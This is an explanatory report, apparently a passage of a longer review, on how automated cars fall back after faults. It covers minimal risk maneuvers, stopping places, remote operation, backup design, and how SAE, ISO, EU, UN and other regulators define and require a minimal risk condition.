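### A ladder of responses

A car that loses its main computer has few options, but most faults are less severe. The table lists the responses open to a car travelling at 105 km/h on a freeway, from least restrictive to most abrupt. The times assume that the exit is 5 km away and that the car brakes at 4 m/s² for the shoulder and in-lane stops and at 8 m/s² for the last entry.

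| Response | What must still work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | Everything that driving within those limits requires, plus a fallback for the next fault | Hours |
| Finish the trip, then go for repair | The same, but only for the planned route | Minutes to an hour |
| Leave at the next exit | Perception ahead and to the sides, knowledge of the car's position, steering, brakes and drive power | About 4 minutes at 80 km/h |
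| Reach the shoulder | Perception ahead, to the side and behind, steering and brakes | About 17 seconds |
| Stop in lane | Enough perception to stay in the lane and avoid the vehicle ahead, steering and brakes | About 7 seconds |
| Brake at once | Brakes, and enough control to keep the car straight | About 4 seconds |

Each step down the ladder needs fewer working parts and less time but usually leaves other drivers with more to do. The car should therefore go only as far down as its fault requires, and it must be able to go further if something else breaks on the way.

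That second requirement limits how long even a fail-operational car should keep driving. A car that has lost one of its two steering motors may still drive well, but it has no spare. If the remaining motor fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing all steering is about 1 in 1.2 million during a five-minute drive to a parking place and 1 in 10,000 over a ten-hour shift.

For the upper rungs, the car has to determine which conditions it can still handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* summarizes a proposal by Colwell and colleagues for a "restricted operational domain", the part of the original ODD in which a car with a damaged subsystem can still operate. Their example is a sensor failure that shortens the car's detection range.

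Suppose the car needs half a second to respond to a stationary obstacle and then brakes at 4 m/s². To stop in time from 105 km/h, it has to detect the obstacle at least 121 m away. If its detection range has fallen to 60 m, it can drive no faster than 72 km/h, and with a range of 25 m, no faster than 44 km/h.

A speed of 44 km/h may be close to normal on a city street. On a freeway, even at 72 km/h the car is 33 km/h slower than the traffic around it, which is dangerous in the same way as stopping, though less so. The restricted ODD for the car with the failed radar may therefore include most of the city but exclude the freeway it is on. If the car can safely reach the next exit, it would then be sensible to leave the freeway there and continue at lower speed.

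### Somewhere to stop

Some roads have no shoulder, and a narrow one may not hold a car. A barrier may also leave no room beyond the shoulder. In *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues report how BSI, the British standards body, ranks stopping places by risk. Designated parking areas carry the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. In-lane stops that block traffic completely carry the highest risk.

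García and colleagues compared the hard shoulder with two kinds of purpose-built refuge. An emergency refuge lane runs along the outside of the shoulder and has room for several stopped cars. A safe harbor is a small parking area inside an interchange, usually behind a barrier. The safe harbor offers the most protection but is the hardest to reach, while the shoulder is the most widely available and the most exposed.

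To find out how much space a refuge lane needs, the researchers had three people drive their own cars along a simulated shoulder and pull in past a parked car. Each driver made ten stops at each of three target speeds (10, 20 and 30 km/h). The researchers adjusted the results for cars that had not stopped in the center of the lane. The average space required ranged from 9.8 m for the shortest car at 10 km/h to 12.9 m for the longest at 30 km/h, and they recommend at least 13 m per car. That is only 0.1 m more than the longest car's average at 30 km/h, so some of its stops probably needed more. They note that a tow truck or an automated car with extensive sensor failures may also need more space.

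The capacity of a safe harbor depends mostly on the shape of the interchange. García and colleagues calculate that with tight ramps of 50 m radius, there is room for 12 cars if the exit and entrance ramps are 125 m apart, and for 100 if they are 250 m apart. With ramps of 200 m radius, there is room for 54 cars if the ramps are 250 m apart, and for none if they are 150 m apart. Many road standards do not generally permit extra access points along ramps, so building a safe harbor may require changing the standards as well as the road.

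García and colleagues assume that a car looking for a refuge lane first slows down on the shoulder, then drives along it at up to 30 km/h until it finds a free space. At that speed, a refuge 1 km away takes two minutes to reach, and the car has to detect obstacles throughout. If its sensors are too damaged to do this, it is better off stopping on the shoulder at once. Refuges therefore help most with ODD exits and with faults that leave the car largely intact.

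Bad weather may cause many ODD exits at once, so the number of refuge spaces matters as well as their distance. García and colleagues do not know how many spaces roads will need, because that depends on how many Level 4 cars there are and what conditions they can handle. They also tested no automated cars or trucks, so the study gives a starting point for design but no evidence about how well refuges would work in traffic.

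### When a remote driver takes over

When a car reaches the edge of its ODD, an operator might avoid the stop by having a human drive it remotely. But the radio connection can then fail in a place the ADS cannot handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a May 2026 preprint, proposes a rule for when to allow this kind of remote driving.

The argument begins with a self-driving car that calls a remote operator for help through a construction zone. If the zone is within the operational design domain (ODD) of the car's automated driving system (ADS), the car should be able to drive through without help. If the zone is outside the ODD, the ADS may be unable to perform a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) there, and the car would be relying on a backup that wasn't designed for that zone.

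Developers often respond by allowing remote driving only where the network is good. The preprint argues that no developer can guarantee the connection, since it depends on cell towers and on how many other people are using them. It proposes a separate ODD for teleoperation (remote driving and remote assistance), limited to conditions in which the car can perform an MRM without any connection, if necessary with a dedicated system.

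The preprint illustrates the rule with a highway that has a speed limit of 80 km/h. The ADS can drive there in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator can drive in rain, and the car's fallback also works then. Neither system can handle snow. The authorities could permit the car to operate in summer, with the remote operator taking over when it rains, but might refuse permission in winter. If it snowed unexpectedly in summer, the car would carry out its MRM as the snow began. To do so, it would have to recognize the change in time. According to the preprint, a car that leaves its ODD unnoticed is in an undefined state.

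The researchers derived this rule for designers and regulators by going through the possible driving modes and the transitions between them, and did not test it on a road. The rule requires proof about a system on the car, which the developer can control, rather than about the connection, which it cannot. But the researchers concede that a system able to reach an MRC without human help is a Level 4 system, so a developer that uses remote operation still has to build one. Remote operation can also extend a car's ODD only to conditions the fallback can handle. This conclusion limits a promise that the researchers describe as common, even though one of them works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars.

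### The case for a different kind of backup

All of these designs add equipment, which costs money and can itself break. A second computer, another set of sensors and a second power supply have to be bought, powered and maintained. The switch between the main system and the backup is a new part that both depend on, so Stolte and colleagues require it to be fail-operational in their example.

The monitor can also trigger unnecessary stops. If the main computer fails once every 10,000 hours but the monitor raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, the car makes ten unnecessary stops for every necessary one. On a freeway, the backup could then cause more danger than it prevents.

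A car with two copies of the main computer can also lose both to a single cause, such as a software error in both copies or the failure of a shared power supply. Suppose that each copy fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that the second copy fails during the 17-second stop after the first failure is about 1 in 2 million, and the car loses both only once in 21 billion hours. But if 1% of failures disable both copies, the car loses both once in a million hours, about 20,000 times as often.

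A single fault can disable both the main system and an identical backup. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a third identical copy would do little to prevent it. A backup with different software, different sensors and a separate power supply is less likely to fail for the same reason as the main system. It only has to bring the car to a stop, so it can also be much simpler, which makes it cheaper and easier to check.

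Ackermann describes a design by vom Dorff and colleagues that takes advantage of this difference. The main planner only has to go silent when it fails, so it can use neural networks, while the second planner has to keep working despite faults. Safe Halt also separates the sensors, but it still uses the main planner's last path and the same steering and brakes, so a fault in any of these can defeat both systems.

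A backup that sits idle can also break without anyone noticing. If it fails once in 10,000 hours and the car checks it every ten hours, a fault goes undetected for five hours on average. The chance that the backup is already broken when the car needs it is then about 1 in 2,000, far higher than the chance that it fails during the stop. Ackermann therefore requires continuous monitoring of Safe Halt while the main system is driving.

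The invented failure rates illustrate why the kind of backup matters, but a developer would need measured rates to show that a particular backup is worth having. A backup is easiest to justify for a part whose loss would leave the car unable to steer, brake or detect obstacles. If losing a sensor only lowers the car's top speed, accepting the lower speed may be cheaper and safer than adding a backup.

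### Combinations that nobody has tested

Car engineers often analyze one fault at a time. With 100 possible faults, that means 100 cases. But those faults can also occur in 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10³⁰ combinations in total. No test program can cover them all, so engineers have to argue that most are impossible, harmless or extremely rare.

Stolte and colleagues apply their terms to particular combinations of faults and avoid calling a whole system fail-safe, because a single combination that the design does not cover would make that claim false. They also question whether engineers can list the faults of a real, complex car as distinct items. A connector that works loose on rough roads, for example, may produce a different fault from one minute to the next.

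Ackermann began with the hypothesis that Safe Halt would make an ADS fail-safe "without any limitations". He concluded more narrowly that Safe Halt met its specified requirements in tests and was highly effective, and he recommends validating it in public traffic. He measured effectiveness as the share of fault combinations for which Safe Halt makes the ADS fail-safe. This measure ignores how often each combination occurs, so a backup could cover 99% of the listed combinations and miss the most common one.

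Fault analysis also leaves out errors that occur when nothing is broken. Stolte and colleagues base their definitions on the assumption that the designers specified the system adequately and accounted for its technical limits. If a car drives into a closed construction zone while all its parts are working, it has no fault in this sense, so its monitor may not start the fallback.

Even for the listed faults, the analysis can show only that the car will reach its MRC. Stolte and colleagues presume in their Level 4 example that this condition is a safe state, and they note that proving it for a given ODD requires further research.

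## Technical standards: what counts as a minimal risk condition

A promise that a car will always reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) means little if every stop counts as one. Engineers on standards committees decide what counts, and they mostly build on the definition in J3016, SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation.

### SAE International's definition

In the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an automated driving system can bring about to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition does not limit the remaining risk or where the car may stop. According to a note, the details depend on the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances. The car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive back to its depot.

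SAE International excludes some stops from its definition of a minimal risk condition (MRC) because of which system performs them. When the automated driving system (ADS) can no longer control the car, a last-resort vehicle function can stop it in its path. SAE calls this function a "failure mitigation strategy", and the resulting stop is not an MRC. The same applies when a Level 3 car stops itself because the person responsible for it takes too long to respond to a request to take over.

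If the car with the failed radar stops in the middle lane of the freeway because the ADS applied the brakes, it is in an MRC. If the main computer had also failed and a separate brake controller had stopped the car at the same spot, it would not be in an MRC, even though the danger to a driver approaching from behind would be the same. Counting only MRCs therefore misses some of the cars that stop in traffic.

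### How the wording has changed since 2014

SAE International published the first edition in January 2014. It took most of its levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added several terms, including "minimal risk condition".

Later editions narrowed what an ADS can do as a fallback. Under SAE International (2016), either a user or an ADS could perform the fallback by continuing to drive or by reaching an MRC. In the 2021 edition, only a user can respond by continuing to drive. An ADS has to reach an MRC, although it may drive there in a "limp-home mode" with limited speed or steering. By that definition, a robotaxi that loses a sensor and keeps carrying passengers at a lower speed is not performing a fallback.

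The definition of an MRC became stricter too. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the 2018 edition's definition, which called an MRC a "condition". A car driving along the shoulder at 10 km/h might have met that definition. SAE International added the words "stable, stopped" in 2021. The 2018 edition discussed failure mitigation strategies, but SAE International first defined them formally in 2021. Its *SAE Levels of Driving Automation Refined for Clarity and International Audience* announced the new definition along with other changes.

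In the newest edition, dated September 20, 2026, SAE International rewrote the short descriptions of the levels. It now describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Smith had written in December 2025 that the term "minimal risk condition" might soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which he thought unfortunate. The public summary of the new edition uses neither term, so it does not confirm the change. But the new term was in use elsewhere by April 2026, when SAE International's *ADS* (2026) used it in a proposed change to a UN regulation on automated driving systems.

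The new term would match the definition better. "Minimal" suggests that no available stop is less risky, whereas the definition requires only a reduction in risk. But a developer who promises a mitigated risk is promising less than one who promises a minimal risk.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a nearly identical version of J3016. In July 2026 that version still used SAE International's 2021 wording, so engineers may be working from two different texts for some time.

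### Smith's argument that Level 3 disappears

In an essay for the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, Smith argues that the definition itself makes Level 4 circular.

A Level 4 system must be able to reach an MRC whenever one is necessary, but what counts as an MRC depends partly on what has failed and what the system can still do. If a developer builds a system that can only stop in its current lane, that stop is the best the system can do, so it counts as the MRC. The system always reaches its MRC and is therefore Level 4. By this reasoning, any system that reliably stops when a human does not take over is Level 4, and no system is left at Level 3. Yet a car that stops in its lane when the driver does not respond has long been the standard example of Level 3.

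SAE International partly answers this by attributing the stop in Smith's example to a failure mitigation strategy, so the ADS has not reached an MRC and the system stays at Level 3. It also writes that some Level 3 systems can reach an MRC when there is a clear shoulder but not when there is none, which makes sense only if stopping in the lane is not enough to reach an MRC. Similarly, when a passenger pulls an emergency lever, the ADS either reaches an MRC, for instance on a shoulder, or stops in its path.

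But these passages conflict with the note that allows an MRC in the current path. They suggest that the committee had a minimum standard in mind but left it out of the definition. The level also depends on whether the stopping function is part of the ADS or the rest of the vehicle. A manufacturer could move the software that stops the car from the vehicle into the ADS and claim a higher level, even though the car would stop in the same place. Manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed the system to do, and SAE International does not measure them, so "Level 4" on a data sheet describes design intent rather than a test result.

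### Attainable and expected conditions

Smith proposes replacing the term "minimal risk condition" (MRC) with two terms. The attainable MRC is the state the car can reach given the limits of the automated driving system (ADS), the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. A weak or damaged ADS therefore makes the attainable MRC worse but doesn't change the expected MRC.

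He illustrates the difference with three Level 4 cars. The first car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car cannot get to the shoulder. The best a human or automated driver could do is stop in the lane, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. That stop is both the attainable and the expected MRC, so the ADS has performed as it should.

The second car is on a narrow road that a blizzard has made impassable for everyone. It too cannot safely reach a shoulder, but it can stop in its lane and is expected to.

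The third car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can still roll and steer, but the ADS cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do, which would make that the attainable MRC. The expected MRC is on the shoulder, because the ADS's limitation is the only thing keeping the car from getting there. Smith concludes that the ADS has failed. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but an ADS, unlike a human, can be redesigned to have spare sensors.

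The car with the failed radar resembles the third example. Its steering and brakes work and the road has a shoulder, so the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder. If changing lanes with damaged sensing is too risky, the ADS should stop in the middle lane, but that stop still doesn't meet the Level 4 requirement. Under SAE International's definition, the same stop would be an MRC.

Smith's proposal amounts to a minimum standard: a car that cannot continue must stop outside the active travel lanes unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent it. A human is responsible for meeting this standard at Level 3, and the ADS is responsible at Level 4. A developer cannot lower the standard by leaving out equipment. If a car has too little backup power to reach the shoulder after its main supply fails, the expected MRC is still a stop on the shoulder, and the car fails to achieve it.

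After the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, Smith applied the same idea to cars waiting for remote assistance. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches an MRC while it waits, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. That label would be awkward for a company whose cars have no driver on board, because it implies that people elsewhere are part of the fallback.

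### The case for a flexible definition

No committee can list every combination of fault, road and weather in advance. A complete ban on in-lane stops could also lead developers to make cars with impaired sensing change lanes. Smith's proposal avoids this because the ADS must still reduce the risk as far as it can, and a stop that falls short of the expected MRC may be the right choice at the time.

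Engineers also need a term for the state that a damaged car actually reached, good or bad. SAE International's definition provides one, which Smith would keep but rename "attainable". He objects to using that term to define the levels of driving automation. He accepts that his version would further complicate a document that people already find complicated.

Smith himself raises the most serious problem, which is that working out the expected MRC requires separating the ADS from the rest of the vehicle. He admits that this is hard in theory and in practice. He asks whether a brake actuator belongs to the ADS, and whether the answer changes if a conventional car would have the same part. In a robotaxi designed from scratch, the systems may be so closely integrated that there is no natural boundary.

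He replies that SAE International already draws this line when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle. That is true, but the line currently determines only what a stop is called. Under his proposal it would also determine whether the ADS had failed, which would give developers a reason to count every troublesome part as belonging to the vehicle.

Smith's comparison of the ADS to a human driver suggests a practical test of whether a competent person driving the same car could have reached the shoulder. A person could do so with a failed radar, since people drive without radar, but not with a broken driveshaft. The test is harder to apply to a robotaxi without a steering wheel, or when one computer runs both the ADS and the power steering.

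Even a clear boundary would not make the expected MRC a safe state. A car stopped on a narrow shoulder, half a meter from traffic moving at 105 km/h, meets Smith's minimum. He also suggested ranking stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. BSI's ranking of stopping places, reported by García and colleagues, partly does this but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

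### Which stop suits which fault

Other groups have tried to decide case by case what counts as a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium noted in 2019 that SAE International's definition gives no criteria for accepting or rejecting a particular stop. It divided minimal risk conditions into two categories, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path", and prefers parking whenever the car can still steer, brake, drive and detect obstacles well enough to leave the lane.

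The consortium then listed circumstances in which stopping in the path is the better or only choice. One is heavy, stop-and-go traffic, because a car may use up its reserve power before it reaches the side of the road. The table gives some of the others.

| What happens | How the consortium classifies the stop in path |
|---|---|
| An axle breaks | MRC |
| An actuator does not carry out its command, even after countermeasures | MRC |
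| Several redundant sensors contradict one another | MRC |
| Sudden white-out snow, a flood or a blocked road with no free shoulder | MRC |
| Several sensors stop working at once, for example in a swarm of insects | Failure mitigation |
| A cyberattack has no known countermeasure | Failure mitigation |
| Backup power fails or runs out | Failure mitigation |
| A passenger uses the emergency stop | Neither |

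Smith would agree with the entries for the broken axle and the flood, where the vehicle or the road prevents a better stop. He would probably disagree with the entry for the contradictory sensors. That fault is in the ADS, so he would expect the car to reach the shoulder and would treat a stop in the lane as a failure.

The last row shows that the vocabulary is unsettled. The consortium does not regard a passenger's emergency stop as a fallback, so in its view the stop cannot end in an MRC. But SAE International's 2021 edition describes the ADS achieving an MRC in that situation. The consortium's summary is also inconsistent, since it calls stopping in the path a valid MRC in all the listed conditions, including those it had put under other headings. The consortium described the paper as interim work, and the list is more useful as a set of cases to design for than as definitions.

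Its design advice is more concrete. A car must be able to make a controlled stop at every moment of a fallback, in case the attempt to park fails. A car that can travel at about 120 km/h should therefore keep enough power in reserve to brake from that speed, which takes 139 m at 4 m/s². Once the car has stopped, a mechanism that needs no power should keep it from rolling away. The consortium also asked standards developers to specify when a car should give up trying to park and stop where it is.

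BSI, by contrast, made its definition less demanding. The first version in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from January 2020, described a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". Taken literally, this would require a developer to show that no other available state was less likely to lead to a collision. Five months later BSI redefined the term as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, which is close to the wording SAE International adopted the following year.

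In 2022, BSI widened the risk in its definition from a crash to "a collision or other loss". "Other loss" could cover harm caused by a stopped car, such as delaying an ambulance, though BSI gives no such example. In 2023, BSI added remotely operated vehicles to the definition.

BSI illustrates its definition with the same two easy cases as FAME, the highway car and the urban shuttle. It does not say what a fast car with a damaged forward lidar should do, a problem similar to that of the car with the failed radar.

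### ISO's requirements for the two simplest stops

SAE International and BSI define the minimal risk condition, but their definitions don't specify how a car should reach it. ISO covers the maneuver for reaching it in ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), which applies to cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5.

ISO divides minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. Traffic-lane stops come in two types. In type 1, a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. In type 2, an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lane boundaries. ISO's use of "in-lane stop" is narrower than ordinary use, because a straight stop can also end in a lane.

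The difference between the two types is small in a city and large on a freeway. On a road that curves with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that brakes in a straight line at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops about 0.3 m off its line. From 105 km/h, it stops 5.6 m off, more than the width of a lane. Depending on the direction of the curve, the car may end up in the neighboring lane or beyond the edge of the road. A straight stop from high speed therefore makes sense only on a straight road or when the car can no longer follow its lane.

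For both types, ISO sets minimum requirements for the speed during the maneuver, what the car must be able to detect, how it controls its speed and direction, and where it stops. The ADS may switch from one type to another during the maneuver. It also has to manage the standstill afterwards and report its status inside and outside the car.

ISO stresses that a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) should stop the car in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, so it is not sudden hard braking. Collision avoidance runs separately and in parallel. The car may break traffic rules if this reduces the risk, and ISO gives the example of stopping in a lane.

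Under ISO's rule, the ADS cannot automatically return to normal driving once an MRM has begun. By contrast, a car following one of Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories abandons it as soon as a new plan passes the check. ISO's rule prevents a car with an intermittent fault from repeatedly stopping and setting off again. But it also means that a false alarm brings the car to a complete stop, and somebody or something has to clear it to continue, so it is more important not to start the maneuver without good reason.

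ISO treats a temporary stop within the ODD, for instance because conditions around the car have changed, as normal driving rather than an MRM. A robotaxi that waits in a lane for a remote assistant's answer might fall into this category. If so, the requirements for MRMs would not apply to it, however long it held up traffic.

ISO also adds to the confusion over Level 3. It lists a person's failure to take over from a Level 3 system among the events that cause the ADS to start an MRM. It then repeats SAE International's definition of a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle rather than the ADS performs the stop after the same event. A car that stops in its lane because its driver has fallen asleep could be in an MRC under the first passage but not under the second. If the first applies, a Level 3 system can reach an MRC without a person's help, and Smith's worry about the missing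 boundary between the levels is justified.

For both traffic-lane stops, ISO describes tests on a test course, including a basic test of the maneuver and one in which a human takes over during it. Passing shows that a car can carry out the stop in those conditions, but not that it would start the stop at the right moment, because ISO leaves out both failure detection and the decision to start. ISO says it does so because there are too many possible triggers and the industry has no agreed way to classify them. Two other standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, cover the design work that makes a system robust against faults.

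The 2024 standard meets part of the consortium's 2019 request by setting requirements and tests for stopping in a lane and general principles for choosing among maneuvers. It also classifies the shoulder stop, but this first part of the standard contains no control requirements or tests for it. ISO began with the simplest maneuvers, which leave a car in traffic and fall at the dangerous end of BSI's ranking.

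These documents record what engineers have agreed to expect, but neither SAE International nor BSI offers a measure of how well a car meets those expectations. SAE International describes its 2026 edition as a taxonomy and "not a safety standard". This creates difficulties when regulators borrow the terms. In its April 2026 comment on the UN regulation, SAE International discussed which failures to reach an MRC a company must report. It pointed out that the regulation requires no report when a car reaches an MRC but stops in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place to stop.

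## Law: what regulators require of a fallback

The laws compared here borrow terms such as "minimal risk maneuver" (MRM) and attach duties to them. They specify what starts the maneuver, where the car may stop, how it must behave on the way, and who may restart the car. Most of these laws work through type approval, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it.

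### UN Regulation 157: the car asks the driver first

The UN's first regulation for an automated driving system (ADS) in traffic covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and MRMs, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in an online catalog of vehicle regulations.

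The car normally begins by asking the driver to take over. Under the amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the reason may be known in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a truck. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

The version adopted in 2020 gave the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver didn't respond, the car had to aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at that rate, so it stops about 19 seconds and half a kilometer after the request. If braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the system performs a separate emergency maneuver.

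After a severe failure, the car can start the MRM without waiting for the driver to respond. A loss of power or brakes counts as severe, but the failure of a single sensor does not unless something else also makes driving unsafe. If our car with the failed forward radar were Level 3, it would ask its driver to take over. If the driver did not respond, it would have to keep driving on its cameras and lidar for at least ten seconds.

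The 2020 text of the regulation had the car stop in its own lane. The 2023 text lists several possible stopping places: an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest traffic lane and the car's own lane. During the MRM, the system must minimize the risk to other road users and to the people in the car. This duty is broader than the legal safety in Pek and Althoff's proofs, because it covers a driver who comes up behind the stopped car and brakes too late. But it has no numerical limit, so it does not settle how much risk to that driver is acceptable.

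Getting the car moving again is simple because someone is in the driver's seat. Under the 2020 version, the system switches off once the car has stopped, the hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move without input from the driver. The driver can continue manually but must restart the engine before using the system again. If the driver is unconscious, the car stays where it is until help arrives.

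Some of these details may have changed since. According to the Council of the EU, the UN forum for vehicle regulations had further amendments to Regulation 157 on its agenda in June 2026.

### The EU's rules for cars without a driver

A robotaxi has no human driver who can take over. The EU's rules for such vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

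The vehicle must perform a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents the automated driving system from doing the whole driving task. After a crash, it must aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition. The regulation doesn't specify whether a car that has already stopped should move again to reach a better place, and moving would be dangerous if someone were lying in front of it. Passengers must also be able to request an MRM. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes an operator, the operator may request one too.

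For a fault that does not significantly affect the ADS, the vehicle only has to respond safely, for example by lowering its top speed. So whether the car with the failed radar has to stop depends on how well it can drive with its remaining sensors. At the edge of its ODD, the car must stop even if every part is working. But manufacturers define the ODD themselves, so the same rainstorm could stop one type of car and not another. They also have to make the ADS anticipate ODD exits, which gives it time to look for a parking place.

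The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place" given the surrounding traffic and the road. This requirement is stricter than SAE International's definition, which requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. The requirement still allows a stop in a traffic lane if every other option is worse.

Smith's distinction between attainable and expected conditions applies here because "possible" could mean possible for the damaged ADS or possible given the road and the rest of the vehicle. Under the first reading, the car with the failed radar may stop in the middle lane if its sensing is too poor for a lane change, while under the second, that stop breaks the rule. The second reading fits the text slightly better, because the text requires the vehicle to account for its remaining performance when a failure affects the brakes or steering but makes no such allowance for damaged sensors.

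While stopping, the vehicle must warn its occupants and other road users and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure.

Unlike SAE International and BSI, the Commission also sets a threshold for overall risk. A vehicle poses an unreasonable risk if it is more dangerous to its occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because the threshold doesn't apply to each stop, a fleet could make some very dangerous stops and still pass if it drove more safely than people the rest of the time.

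### Leaving the minimal risk condition in the EU

Under EU rules, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only once the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that the automated driving system's self-checks are enough to confirm this, whereas ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved.

The rule works well if the cause was heavy rain that has passed. But a failed radar will not recover by itself, so the car has to stay where it is, even in the middle lane of a freeway.

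After an MRM, the Commission allows an operator, on board or remote, to ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever still works. The remote operator may not drive the vehicle, but someone standing within 10 m and in sight of it may do so with a handheld control, also at up to 6 km/h if the vehicle is not built for ordinary manual driving.

A speed of 6 km/h is enough to clear an intersection. On a freeway, a car that needs 60 m to get from the middle lane to the shoulder would take 36 seconds at that speed. With 1,200 vehicles an hour in each lane, 12 vehicles would arrive in each lane in that time, each approaching almost as fast as it would approach a stationary car. Using the handheld control would also put a person on the freeway.

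It is unclear how this exception fits with the rule that the cause must be gone first. The Commission may regard a vehicle creeping to the roadside as still in its MRC, but the Commission's definition of an MRC requires the vehicle to be stopped.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves these general requirements unchanged and adds rules for cars that park themselves. It is part of a plan to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with self-parking cars. Such a car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must enter an MRC immediately after detecting damage or misuse. A driver can then end the MRC by switching to manual mode and driving away. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left its ODD, it may continue at once. A car park is the easiest setting for such rules because traffic is slow and someone who can drive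 is often nearby.

### Remote supervisors in Germany and Switzerland

German and Swiss law is more specific about the person who supervises the car remotely. German law calls this person the *Technische Aufsicht* (technical supervisor), and Swiss law the operator. According to Kröger and Brettin, a stopped car's ADS proposes one or more maneuvers for returning to traffic, and the supervisor checks them and approves one.

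In Germany, if the car cannot find a maneuver and asks for help, the supervisor has to suggest one. The supervisor may carry it out once the ADS has accepted it, and may switch off the ADS if necessary. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move the car, only a person at the scene may move it by remote control.

The supervisor and the ADS must agree before a German car moves, so each can catch the other's mistakes. But they often rely on the same information. The supervisor's main source is the stationary car's sensors, so if a damaged sensor misses a motorcycle in the next lane, the ADS and the supervisor may both miss it.

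The Swiss rule avoids moving a car over an unreliable radio link, but the car stays where it is until someone reaches it.

### The UN's global regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 can also serve countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

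Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty of the draft on July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation becomes binding six months later, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Individual countries can still opt out.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) than on tests with fixed pass marks. A co-chair of the drafting group explained this to the forum in March 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

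The UN fallback rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed explanation of the term, under which the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how or where. The car should stop completely with its parking brake on, and it may switch on its hazard lights. It might, for example, stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

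These examples span nearly all of BSI's ranking of stopping places, from some of the safest to the most dangerous. The manufacturer must justify its choice in the safety case, and an authority must decide whether the justification is good enough. This approach suits a technology whose designs differ widely, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same in-lane stop.

The drafters had not settled what to expect of cars without a driver. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a passage in the draft guidance that would have let systems without a fallback user meet a lower standard. SAE proposed that after leaving its ODD, a system with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. Another proposal that month, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended omitting an explanation of how the two kinds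 of vehicle differ, because the experts had not fully explored the question. They postponed it to the next phase of work, whose final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### China's mandatory standard

China has gone further in specifying where a car should stop. On July 30, 2026, it published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later.

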